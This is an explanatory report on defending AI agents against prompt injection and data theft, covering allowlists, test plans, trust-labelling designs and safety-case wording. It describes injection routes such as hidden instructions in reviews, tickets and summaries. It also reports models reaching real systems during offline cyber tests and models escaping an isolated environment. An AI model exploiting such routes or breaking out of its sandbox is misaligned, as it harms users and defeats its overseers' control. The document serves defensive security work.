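Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are a more serious example, because the boundary was missing altogether. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during simulated hacking exercises. A partner company had built the exercises and their test environment, which should have had no internet connection. After a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet without either of them knowing.

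In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first review had covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, but had missed a set of tests that also had access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection and found no other case as serious. An organisation that checks only the sessions it believes were exposed can miss others in the same way.

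Blocking everything is the simplest network rule, yet two companies with considerable security expertise failed to notice for about six months that it wasn't in force. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Trying once to open an outside website before each exercise would probably have exposed the problem.

The models' instructions made matters worse by telling them they had no internet access. The models often treated the real systems they found as part of the simulation, although Anthropic now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write the boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a fact about the environment. The same advice applies to a company's agent. If its instructions say it can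 reach only vetted sources and the restriction fails, those instructions give the agent a reason to trust whatever it finds.

### How the list grows

A correct list can become a bad one through small approvals. When an agent asks to contact an unfamiliar site halfway through a task, the developer can approve it in a second, but finding out who can write to that site or read what the agent sends there may take half an hour.

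Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The study in which only 13.6% of developers refused a planted dangerous command is better evidence of it. According to Hyrax, a site that reported the details, people refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request because they have approved so many.

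If an agent asks about four new sites a week, and its user approves 97% of them and saves each approval, the list will gain about 200 entries in a year. The four requests a week are an invented figure, and users may approve new sites less often than other prompts. Even at half the rate, the company would soon have a list that nobody had reviewed.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so developers seem to read longer proposals with some care. That is a reason to handle new sites through written proposals instead of prompts. A developer could propose adding each site to the central list and explain why, and someone else would have to approve the change.

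Lists also grow when software combines several of them. Claude Code merges domain entries from different settings files unless an administrator locks the list. GitHub adds each repository's entries to the organisation's, and by default each repository decides whether Copilot's firewall is on. Copilot's code-review tool has its own firewall settings. A reviewer therefore has to examine the combined list that the software applies in each place, because the central file may hold only part of it.

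### Locking the central list

Centrally managed settings can make Claude Code accept only the domains they list and refuse all others without asking. Docker's *Policies* describes a similar arrangement for its sandboxes, in which an organisation's rules replace a developer's own unless the administrator delegates the decision.

OpenAI's published setup for its own staff is less strict than blocking every unlisted domain. The proxy always blocks one named text-sharing site, pastebin.com, but staff can get approval for an unfamiliar domain. According to OpenAI, a user can allow an action once or for the rest of the session, so exceptions don't carry over to later sessions. An automated reviewer also handles some requests, so users see fewer approval prompts.

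The setup also shows why a reviewer needs to check more than the domain list. OpenAI lets its agents run some common commands outside the sandbox without approval. Its sample rules include one for viewing proposed code changes on GitHub, although github.com is not among the domains the sample allows automatically. The rule is a reasonable convenience for developers, but on a public project it can expose the agent to text written by a stranger.

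Claude Code's domain lock has a similar gap. It applies only to commands inside the sandbox, and the list of programs excluded from the sandbox has no matching lock. A developer who can't add a site to the allowlist may still be able to exclude a program that contacts that site.

A locked list is also more work for the company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Records of blocked requests make the list easier to maintain. Docker's log counts the requests to each blocked host, and Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. An administrator can review these records once a day and approve what the agents need.

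### A test plan

The company first needs a test domain that isn't on any of its lists, with a server that records every request it receives. Testers can then try each route on the map.

1. **Try a forbidden address through every route.** For each tool, the tester asks the agent to open a page on the test domain and then a page on an approved one. The first request should fail and the second should succeed. If both fail, the network may simply be down, and the test shows nothing about the list.
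2. **Vary the kind of request.** The tester repeats this with a bare IP address, a redirect from an approved site, a domain-name lookup and a connection that isn't ordinary web traffic.
3. **Put a harmless marker in each approved source.** The marker is an instruction to add a meaningless, unique word to the answer. The tester then gives the agent an ordinary task that should lead it to read that source.
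4. **Repeat the tests after every change.** This includes updates to the agent or proxy, new settings and new tool servers.

Anthropic's firewall script for containers runs a small version of the first test. In the copy on CodeFactor, the script reports an error if it can reach an unlisted website or can't reach GitHub. Both checks use web requests, but according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the firewall also allowed outgoing domain-name lookups and SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. The second step matters because a container could pass both checks with those two routes still open.

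The test requests have to come from the agent. In Claude Code, a command that a person types at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it usually doesn't test the sandbox's restrictions. The tester should also compare the test server's records with the proxy's log. If a request reached the server but isn't in the log, it went around the proxy. If it appears in neither, the agent may never have tried to send it, even if its answer says it did.

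Testers should add markers to each source through the least trusted route the company knows about. For the example deployment, that means an email to the tracker, a guest's edit to the wiki and an issue from an outside account on one of the company's own public repositories. Testers should not post markers on other people's websites, but they can use a test copy of an outside page. Removing all the markers after the test prevents a colleague's agent from finding them.

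In a marker test, the agent's tool records show whether the text arrived, and its answer shows whether the model obeyed it. If the company has moved customers' emails to a store that the coding agent can't read, the emailed marker should never arrive. If it does, the restriction has failed, even if the model ignores the marker.

Updates can change the boundary without any change to the list. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy would connect to whatever address an approved hostname led to, including services on the user's own machine. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after a user had disabled them. The documentation changes too. In May 2026, the section of Anthropic's guide on what the sandbox doesn't cover listed only file tools and screen control. By October, it also listed web tools, tool servers and hooks.

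After its own incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. A company can similarly run a short automatic check at the start of each session. It can run the full test plan whenever the setup changes, since trying five kinds of request on each of ten routes takes only 50 attempts.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the testers run 300 trials and none fails. If each trial is independent and has a probability p of failing, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

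p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no trial fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 30 trials give a limit of about 10%, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation suits the marker tests, because a model may ignore an instruction in one session and follow it in the next. It is much less useful for the proxy, which normally treats identical requests identically, so sending the same forbidden request 300 times shows little more than sending it once. For the proxy, testers should instead try different routes, settings and kinds of request, and treat any failure as a defect to fix.

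The trials also have to match the claim. If the testers spread 300 trials evenly over ten sources, each source gets only 30, and the limit for any one source is about 10%. Trials on last month's model don't count towards a claim about this month's.

Even a correct 1% limit on an attack's success rate offers little protection from an attacker who can keep trying. If an instruction in a support email works 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 300 emails has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300). A real attacker would also change the wording after each failure. Cursor refused the first version of a hostile ticket but obeyed a later one, so 300 trials of the first version could have all ended in refusal without revealing that a reworded ticket would work.

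An attacker may also find a flaw that nobody has thought to test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. Staff closely supervise the attempt, which runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. A company that gives its agent valuable data should commission a similar exercise from people who can change their approach after each failure. They may find a hole that the routine tests missed, but if they find none, that result can't be converted into a failure rate.

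## Labelling content by its author instead of its location

A domain allowlist can't separate a shop's product description from a stranger's review on the same page, however well the list is enforced and tested. The main alternative is to give each piece of content a provenance label, which records who wrote it or how far to trust it. Software outside the model then limits what the agent can see or do when low-trust text is involved.

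### One page, two authors

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a bow tie if its reviews are good. The product page contains the shop's description and "buy" button, but also a customer's review with hidden instructions to change the user's password.

Labelling software marks the description and button as the operator's and the review as a customer's. It can then hide the review from the model that plans the agent's actions. The planning model sees only a placeholder, but it can send a question about the review to a second model, which reads the review and has no tools. If the question is whether the review is positive, the software accepts only "yes" or "no", so the answer can't contain the instructions about the password. Those instructions could still make the second model answer wrongly, and the user might end up with a bad tie.

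The software can also let the planning model read the review and restrict its actions afterwards. To do this, it has to track trust as the agent combines texts. If trusted content scores 1 and untrusted content 0, the usual rule is:

trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

A summary of the description and the review therefore scores 0, and the software can block password changes while the agent is using that summary.

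Labels can also record who may read the content. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco without approval.

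### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 applied these ideas to agents. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program, and a separate model handles untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks a policy before every tool call. An attacker's text can change a value, such as an address found in an email, but not the program's steps.

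CaMeL is secure partly because it plans before reading anything, but this also makes it rigid. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists its published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking. No attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks, compared with 83.0% for an undefended agent. On AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark whose tasks require replanning, CaMeL completed none. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to teams of agents and predicts that it will fail fewer tasks as models get better at planning.

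*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and checks the labels before each tool call. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced an experimental version in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent that sorts GitHub issues reads a hostile one and then opens a file of secrets. The software blocks the agent's comment because the file's contents are labelled "private" and the commenting tool accepts only public content.

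FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL, but one untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. An agent whose job is to change code could then lose permission to do so after reading a customer's ticket. Developers can send blocked actions to a person for approval instead, but people approve too many of these requests.

Microsoft's labels for GitHub content still depend on location. Microsoft and GitHub added them to the connector that Invariant Labs had attacked, marking content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This stops that attack, but if an integration copies a customer's email into an issue in a private repository, the customer's text counts as trusted. Microsoft describes finer-grained labels as future work.

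### Chrome's limits on origins

Google's Chrome browser restricts agents by origin, roughly the part of a web address that identifies the site. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists for each task: origins the agent may only read, and origins where it may also click and type. A gating function that receives no web content determines which origins are relevant. Chrome doesn't show the model embedded frames from unrelated origins, such as adverts.

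This is more precise than a fixed allowlist because the lists change with the task. But it doesn't separate a shop's description from its customers' reviews, since both have the same origin. Parker names user reviews as a route for injection, and Chrome relies on other defences against such injection. One is a separate model that sees only a description of each proposed action and can veto the action.

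Chrome's first version tracked only the origins where the agent could act. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says that Chrome limits agents to relevant origins but doesn't mention a separate list of origins they may read, so a company shouldn't assume one is in force. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with AI agents in early 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They found that Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for one site to steal another's data through the agent, if an injection succeeded. They completed the attack only on OpenAI's Atlas browser, and Google may have tightened Chrome's limits since.

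### Untrusted Content Masking

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) turns the placeholder idea into a working system. The site's code marks each untrusted element, and a script replaces it with a numbered placeholder before the agent sees the page. The agent can ask a second model at most five questions about each hidden element per task. The second model can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from at most ten options.

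The design assumes that an attacker fully controls any model that reads the attacker's text, so it doesn't rely on the second model resisting the injection. It does require correct labels and an honest site owner. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using it with an allowlist of trusted domains and relying on weaker defences elsewhere. A company that already has an allowlist would therefore keep it and add masking.

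The agent kept most of its usefulness in tests. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, three models did about as well with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a working copy of GitLab with 41 kinds of task, the agent gave up on four that needed free text, such as finding the name of a project's most active contributor. It could do these when the second model was allowed to return text that the user had approved.

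To test security, the team planted attacks with 12 goals in GitLab issues. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the team strengthened them. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and never with masking. Twelve goals make a small test, but the attacks failed under masking mainly because the design kept them from the planning model.

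Masking can't prevent false answers. Suppose a user wants to invite a colleague to a repository whose name is hidden. The agent asks the second model about each repository in turn and acts on the first "yes". An attacker could give their repository a name that misleads the second model into answering "yes", and the agent would then send the invitation from the wrong repository. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates and treating two "yes" answers as a sign of tampering.

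The typed answers would be a bigger problem for the coding agent in the example deployment. It could learn a bug's severity and the product version, but not the customer's account of how to reproduce the bug. An employee would have to approve or rewrite that account first, much as if the company kept the tickets in a separate store.

### Prismata

Most websites don't mark untrusted elements, so *Prismata*, a Berkeley design (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026), uses a model to infer the labels. An injection could also manipulate the labelling model, so *Prismata* shows that model only a small part of the page at a time.

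A web page is a tree in which sections contain smaller sections and eventually text and buttons. For each button, link or form field, Prismata extracts the path from the top of the tree down to that element. It gives a model only this path and the user's task, and the model determines whether the task requires the element. In the bow tie example, the hostile review isn't on the path to the password settings, so it can't influence the decision about them. Prismata should therefore disable the settings, since the purchase doesn't require them.

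A second check deals with untrusted text that does lie on the path. It works downwards one level at a time, fixing each label before it reads the next level. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything below as customers' text without reading it. No element can receive more trust than the one that contains it. Prismata then removes low-trust content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. Each element e gets the lower of the two permissions:

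permission(e) = min(task check(e), path check(e))

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, with an agent that ran on GPT-5.4-mini. They added pop-ups designed to make the agent click a malicious link. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate across three kinds of pop-up from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there were no attacks, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, or by about one-ninth. The cost of running 20 tasks rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused many of its labels.

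Pop-ups are a fairly easy test because tasks rarely need them and Prismata can remove them. The results are less informative about reviews the user asked the agent to read. Villa and colleagues leave out attacks that stay within the task, such as a fake review that persuades the agent to choose a worse product.

### ROPE

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao et al., 2026) lets the agent read everything but restricts the values it can use in its actions. For instance, the recipient of a payment has to come from an accepted source, which can be the user's request, a sender or account that the user named and the platform has authenticated, or the user's own records, such as past orders.

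Before the task starts, a model called the router reads the request and other trusted information, but no web pages or emails. It picks a rule for each sensitive value, such as a payee or an email address. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. It allows an action only if each value that needs an accepted source appears in full in text from such a source. Rewording an injection doesn't affect this check, because the result depends on where a value came from, not on how persuasive the surrounding text is.

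In one test, a user asked the agent to download a document that Lily had shared by email and send her a summary. ROPE accepted the address on Lily's email because the user had named her and the platform had recorded the sender. A different system, which planned from the request alone, guessed the wrong address. A third, which hid untrusted text, sent the summary to the user instead of Lily.

ROPE treats an ordinary web page as a single untrusted block because the platform can't verify who wrote each part. It wouldn't take a payee from the shop's description or from the review, so it suits email, payments and tickets better than web pages.

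In tests on AgentDyn with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, ROPE cut attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. The best rival design with similarly strong security completed 18.3%. An attacker that kept rewriting its instructions did hardly any better against ROPE, whereas on another model it raised attack success against that rival from 7.1% to 28.5%. Some of ROPE's designers also helped create AgentDyn and the rewriting attack, so tests by other teams would be valuable.

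| Design and test | Attack success without it | With it | Tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking, GitLab issues | 17% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Prismata, pop-ups on WebArena | 85.5% | 0.7% | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| ROPE, AgentDyn | 49.6% | 0.3% | 46.7% | 36.7% |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because the attacks and models differ, and the 100% for masking comes from one simple commenting task. The agents ran on models that are now old or small, so current models would probably resist more attacks unaided. Any score near zero should also be read with caution, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues reached 0% on AgentDojo with a model that simply cleaned each tool's output, and concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

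Across AgentDyn, AgentDojo and four models, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. Of these, 44 were on AgentDojo, which the 0.3% figure doesn't cover. In 23 cases, the agent only recommended a hotel that an attacker was promoting, so there was no action to check. In 21, the attacker's content, such as a phishing link, went to a recipient that ROPE correctly allowed. In the other seven, the user had let text that an attacker could write determine a sensitive value.

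ROPE usually blocks actions in that last situation, which also stops legitimate work. For example, one user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because it could not tell the real number from one an attacker had put there.

### When a label is wrong

All these designs depend on someone or something to assign the labels or choose the trusted sources.

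| Design | Who decides what to trust | What a mistake can allow |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The interpreter, which records each value's source | An action with an attacker's value |
| FIDES | The developer of each tool | An action steered by an attacker's text, or a leak of private data |
| Chrome | The gating function | Reading or acting on an unrelated site |
| Untrusted Content Masking | The site's owner, or a model | An attacker's text in front of the planning model |
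| Prismata | A model that reads the page's structure | A harmful button that stays active |
| ROPE | The platform's records, with rules that the router picks | A payment or message to an attacker |

Nikolić and colleagues tested one such mistake by marking the issue description, which carried their attacks, as trusted. The attack success rate rose from zero to 6%. They note that this is below the 8% for the warning prompt, but with 12 attack goals the difference could easily be chance. The wrong label removed the hard guarantee, so the agent again depended on the model not following the attack.

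They also tested whether a model could label real sites from their structure, with all the text removed. It missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. An attacker needs only one missed place they can write in. Labelling by hand took the team 15 to 30 rules per site, which is manageable for a short allowlist, but someone has to check the rules whenever a site changes its layout. *Secure-CUA* (2026) also uses hand-written rules, and accepts automatic labels only if they cover untrusted content as well as those rules do.

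Villa and colleagues reply with a bound on how often an attacker could influence Prismata's labels. They used models to find 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 saved web pages. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) had a button, link or field beneath them in the page's tree. In 94 cases (0.10% of the total), the labelling model had no heading or other cue beforehand. Of those, 79 were ordinary links, which Villa and colleagues consider low-risk on well-built sites. The other 15 make up 0.017% of the total.

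The bound is useful, but it describes where untrusted text happens to be, not the chance that an attack will succeed. An attacker can look for a site with a gap, and 8.7% of the 1,086 places where the text had a control beneath it lacked a cue. Villa and colleagues also exclude links to other sites as outside the kind of attack they study, which is questionable because the pop-ups in their own tests worked by getting the agent to click such a link.

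A label can be wrong even if the attacker didn't influence it. On 20 test pages, Villa and colleagues compared several models' labels with a human expert's. Even with the most cautious model, the expert would have excluded 1.3% of the elements that Prismata let through. That is two or three mistakes on a page with 200 such elements, and they acknowledge that even one could matter. Their stronger claim is that an injection can influence only the labels of elements whose paths contain it, so an attacker who fools the labelling model in one place doesn't gain control of the whole page.

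ROPE limits its router's mistakes differently, by letting a company forbid the router to relax any rule. Without that ban, 0.3% of attacks succeeded with Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, but 5.8% succeeded with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash because it relaxed far more of the default rules. The ban reduced attack success to zero for every router tested, but with the cheaper ones the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks.

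Labelling mistakes do less damage if unlabelled content counts as untrusted. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) reverses masking by hiding everything except what its rules identify as trusted, so a part of the page that nobody anticipated stays hidden. Developers using FIDES should check its default, because Microsoft's May announcement described output from an unlabelled tool as trusted, whereas the documentation describes it as untrusted. In both descriptions the output counts as public, so forgetting to label a tool that returns secrets removes the protection against leaking them.

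A correct label can also get lost. Some coding agents summarise a long session to save space, and *Compaction Laundering* (2026) found that the summaries don't record where each statement came from. A note from a stranger's README then looks the same as one from the user. In some agents, planted text could reappear as a message from the user. The software therefore has to keep labels outside the text that the model rewrites, and treat a summary as no more trustworthy than its least trusted source.

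### When a trusted author is hostile

Even perfect labels record only who wrote something. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) similarly notes that labels on agents' stored memories reflect the channel a memory came through, not whether it is true. If an intruder takes over the shop's account and puts instructions in the product description, the label "operator" is correct and masking leaves the text visible. Operators placed about four-fifths of the injections in the Common Crawl count. Masking would hide none of those, although many were in places an agent viewing the page wouldn't see.

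Nikolić and colleagues assume that a domain's owner is honest because half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with a reputation to protect. That is a fair reason to expect honest owners, but it doesn't stop someone from stealing an employee's password or buying a lapsed domain. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) traces each change on a page to the script that made it. This could expose a hacked advertising script, but not a false description that the shop's own system published.

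ROPE has the same limit. If the user tells the agent to follow Alice's email and an attacker controls her email account, the platform correctly records which account sent the message, but the attacker wrote it. ROPE could then allow a payment to a bank account number in that message. An insider could do the same from their own email account.

Labels therefore narrow the trusted-content assumption but do not remove it. The company no longer has to trust everyone who can write on the shop's site, as it does with a plain domain list, but it still has to trust the shop's staff, the security of their accounts and whatever assigns the labels. That is far fewer people, and the company can at least ask the shop how it protects those accounts.

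In the example deployment, labels would help most with tickets that mix customers' and engineers' text. The tracker already records which account posted each part, so the software could show the coding agent the engineers' comments and hide the customer's text. But text that an integration copies in may appear under the integration's account, so the company should label those accounts untrusted, even though they belong to its own systems.

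## Wording the claim in a safety case

The reviewer has to approve or reject a written claim, however carefully a company checks its sources and limits its agent. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that showing a system is safe takes a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds a fourth part, the scope within which the argument holds. Scope matters here because the same allowlist can be adequate for an agent that only reads files and useless for one that can also publish them.

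### Two published wordings

In May 2026, Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's sandbox stated that even an agent manipulated by an attacker "cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers". Under limitations, the same guide warned that allowing broad domains such as github.com could let data leak.

A promise that an allowlist stops an agent from sending data to an attacker's server could be true while an attacker steals the data. GitHub runs github.com, so an agent that publishes private code in a public repository there has sent nothing to an attacker's server, yet the attacker can read the code. A reviewer needs to know who can read the data, but the promise covers only who runs the site that receives it. The promise can also be false, because an attacker can buy a listed domain after its registration lapses.

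By October 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the guide and removed the list of benefits. It now says that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary". The new wording is more accurate, but it gives a reviewer little to check because hardly any test result could contradict "reduces risk".

The guide's technical details contain a more useful statement for a safety case. If an administrator turns on either of two strict settings, the proxy refuses unlisted hosts in every permission mode. A tester could disprove that with a single request. The condition is important because, without either setting, Claude Code's mode that skips approval prompts also lets sandboxed commands contact unlisted hosts.

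In its January 2026 post on link safety, OpenAI instead names one guarantee, that the agent will not end up "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". Directly below, it says the safeguards don't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, that a page contains no harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in every sense. The post still had this wording in July.

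This is the better model for a company to follow, because anyone who copies the guarantee into a safety case will see the exclusions next to it. The guarantee still needs careful reading, because "quietly" excludes leaks that happen after a user clicks through a warning, and "through the URL itself" excludes anything the agent types into a form. OpenAI says only that the safeguards are "aimed at" this guarantee, and the post doesn't mention the letter-by-letter leak through indexed pages that OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper.

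In March, OpenAI described the same safeguard more broadly, saying it was designed to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party. A company should rely on the January wording because it is closer to what the software does. The software checks an address against an index, which can't show whether the agent chose that address to convey a secret.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

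| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a domain list support it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent comes across planted text by chance less often | Injection rates on the listed sites and elsewhere, and how much the agent reads | Yes, if the listed sites really have fewer injections |
| The agent can't reach unlisted hosts | A map of every route, locked settings, and tests run through the agent | Yes, if software enforces the list on every route |
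| The company has identified everyone who can write to each source | Account lists, sign-up rules, and a trace of every system that copies text in | No |
| No attacker-controlled text reaches the agent | The evidence for the two claims above, plus grounds for trusting every writer or a review of all the text | No |
| Attacker-controlled text does no harm if it arrives | A list of harms, and a limit outside the model that blocks each one | No, although a list helps to prevent theft |

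The claim about unlisted hosts provides the most assurance for the least work. It doesn't depend on how the model behaves, and one successful request to an unlisted host would disprove it. The claim about chance encounters is weaker than it looks because it no longer applies once an attacker targets the company's agent.

Identifying the writers is harder, and it doesn't show that they are honest or that their accounts are secure. To claim that no attacker-controlled text gets through, the company would have to show both or read every edit before the agent does.

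The strongest claim is that hostile text does no harm, but it doesn't depend on the claims that the writers are known or that hostile text is kept out. A company that can't establish who writes on GitHub can skip those two claims and work on limiting the damage. It can't count on the model to ignore hostile text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that studies of defences show a partial reduction in risk and no general solution.

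The company therefore has to assume that the attacker controls the agent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the possible damage is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Let A be everything the surrounding software allows the agent to do, and H everything that would cause one of the harms on the company's list. The claim holds only if the two sets have nothing in common:

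A ∩ H = ∅

Both sets have to include sequences of actions, because reading a private file and commenting on a public issue may each be harmless alone but can leak the file when combined. A domain list removes requests to unlisted hosts from A. It leaves everything the agent can do on its own machine and on listed sites, such as deleting files or adding a flaw to the code. To remove those actions, the company has to take away permissions or require someone's approval.

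David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Many software projects let a stranger propose a code change, because a maintainer reviews it before accepting it, but no company would let a stranger browse its private code. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' tickets shouldn't have access to private code, which rules out the example deployment as the company first set it up.

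*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves limits on the damage for some agents, in about 31,600 lines of computer-checked definitions and proofs. The proofs cover only leaks, and only agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. They exclude agents whose model chooses every tool call, because those agents have no fixed plan to compare their behaviour with. Most coding agents work this way, since they can't plan a repair before seeing the bug.

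### The case for lists and the case against

In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA recommend limiting agents' network access, "via a strict allowlist where possible", and sending any traffic the agent needs through a monitored gateway. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and the agencies expect those agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

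An allowlist is also practical, because it is easy to set up and a proxy enforces it whatever the model does. It should defeat most opportunistic theft. An attacker who plants text without targeting a particular company can't know what is on the victim's allowlist, so the agent will probably be told to send the data to a server that isn't on it, as in Lan and colleagues' test.

Some supporters claim more than this evidence supports. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that with sandboxing, even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated" and can't affect the user's overall security. But the sandbox lets commands change files in the project folder, because a coding agent has to edit code. If an injected instruction makes the agent add a flaw there and the user releases the program, everyone who installs it gets the flaw.

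Critics object mainly to the word "trusted". Anthropic's current guide makes the user responsible for allowing only trusted domains, and Cursor and OpenAI have given their users similar advice. Leaving that check to the customer is reasonable, since Anthropic can't know who edits a customer's wiki. But a customer who writes "the agent reads only trusted sources" in a safety case is claiming to have shown that the vendor's condition is met, when the vendor's guide only states the condition.

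The critics are right about reading restrictions, but the supporters are right about sending restrictions. David C wants designers to focus more on fixed rules that limit what a system can do than on keeping malicious content away from the model. A sending restriction is such a rule, whereas a reading restriction is meant to keep content out. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

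Advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA supports lists in the same limited way. The agencies are concerned with agents that exceed their limits without being told to, and they don't treat prompt injection as the main cause of such incidents. Their recommendation is therefore good support for the claim that an agent can't reach unlisted hosts, but it isn't evidence that the text on listed hosts is clean.

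A company that can't show its sources are clean should still keep its allowlist, because dropping it would remove the protection against theft without making the sources any cleaner.

### A claim for the coding agent

Suppose the software company has adopted the narrower rules for its coding agent. The agent runs in a container and reads approved wiki pages, tickets written by employees and a reviewed copy of the documentation. It installs packages from the internal mirror and pushes its work to one branch of a private repository. The company's draft claim might read:

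> Until 1 March 2027, while the coding agent runs in the company's container with the attached settings, it cannot pass source code, customer data or login keys to anyone outside the company, even if it follows an attacker's instructions. This claim does not cover the suppliers that host the model and the repository. Nothing the agent writes reaches customers until an engineer has approved it. The company does not claim that the agent never reads an attacker's text or that its code is correct.

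The first four premises below support the claim about theft, and the other two support the claim about what reaches customers. The evidence is invented, but it is the kind such a company could collect.

| Premise | A defeater | Evidence held | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the agent's traffic goes through the proxy | An online search tool sends requests from its own machines | Web search is off; test requests to a forbidden domain failed on every known route | Someone may have missed a route, or the container may have an unknown flaw |
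| The proxy allows only the listed destinations, with the company's own logins | A request to GitHub carries an attacker's login | The proxy replaces the login on every GitHub request; an upload to an outside test account failed | Another GitHub feature may accept data without a login |
| No outsider can read what the agent writes at those destinations | The tracker emails the agent's comment to a customer | Permission settings checked on 1 December; a test customer received nothing | Someone may have changed a setting since then |
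| Nobody runs the agent's code with open internet access before an engineer has read it | A push to the branch starts an automated test on GitHub's machines | Automated tests on that branch wait for an engineer's approval | An engineer may run the code on a laptop before reading it |
| The repository rejects changes that no engineer has approved | An administrator overrides the rule | The repository's settings; an unapproved test change failed | Engineers may approve a harmful change |
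| The agent has no other way to change what customers use | The workspace contains a key for publishing releases | A search of the workspace found no keys | The search may not recognise every kind of key |

The premise about running the agent's code is easy to overlook because the agent doesn't break any network rule. It pushes code to an approved branch, and another computer runs that code outside the proxy. If the agent has followed an injected instruction, the code could then send out private data. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment covers this case with a more general warning that companies should make sure an agent with broad credentials for an allowed domain can't use that domain to trigger other network requests or leak data.

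*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes eliminative argumentation, a method of building an assurance argument by eliminating its defeaters. In the example, turning off web search eliminates one defeater completely. Making automated tests wait for approval eliminates another but leaves a related one, the engineer's laptop. The company could address the laptop by requiring engineers to run the branch only in the same kind of container, with the same proxy. Until it does, a careful reviewer should reject the claim about theft or add the laptop to the claim's exceptions.

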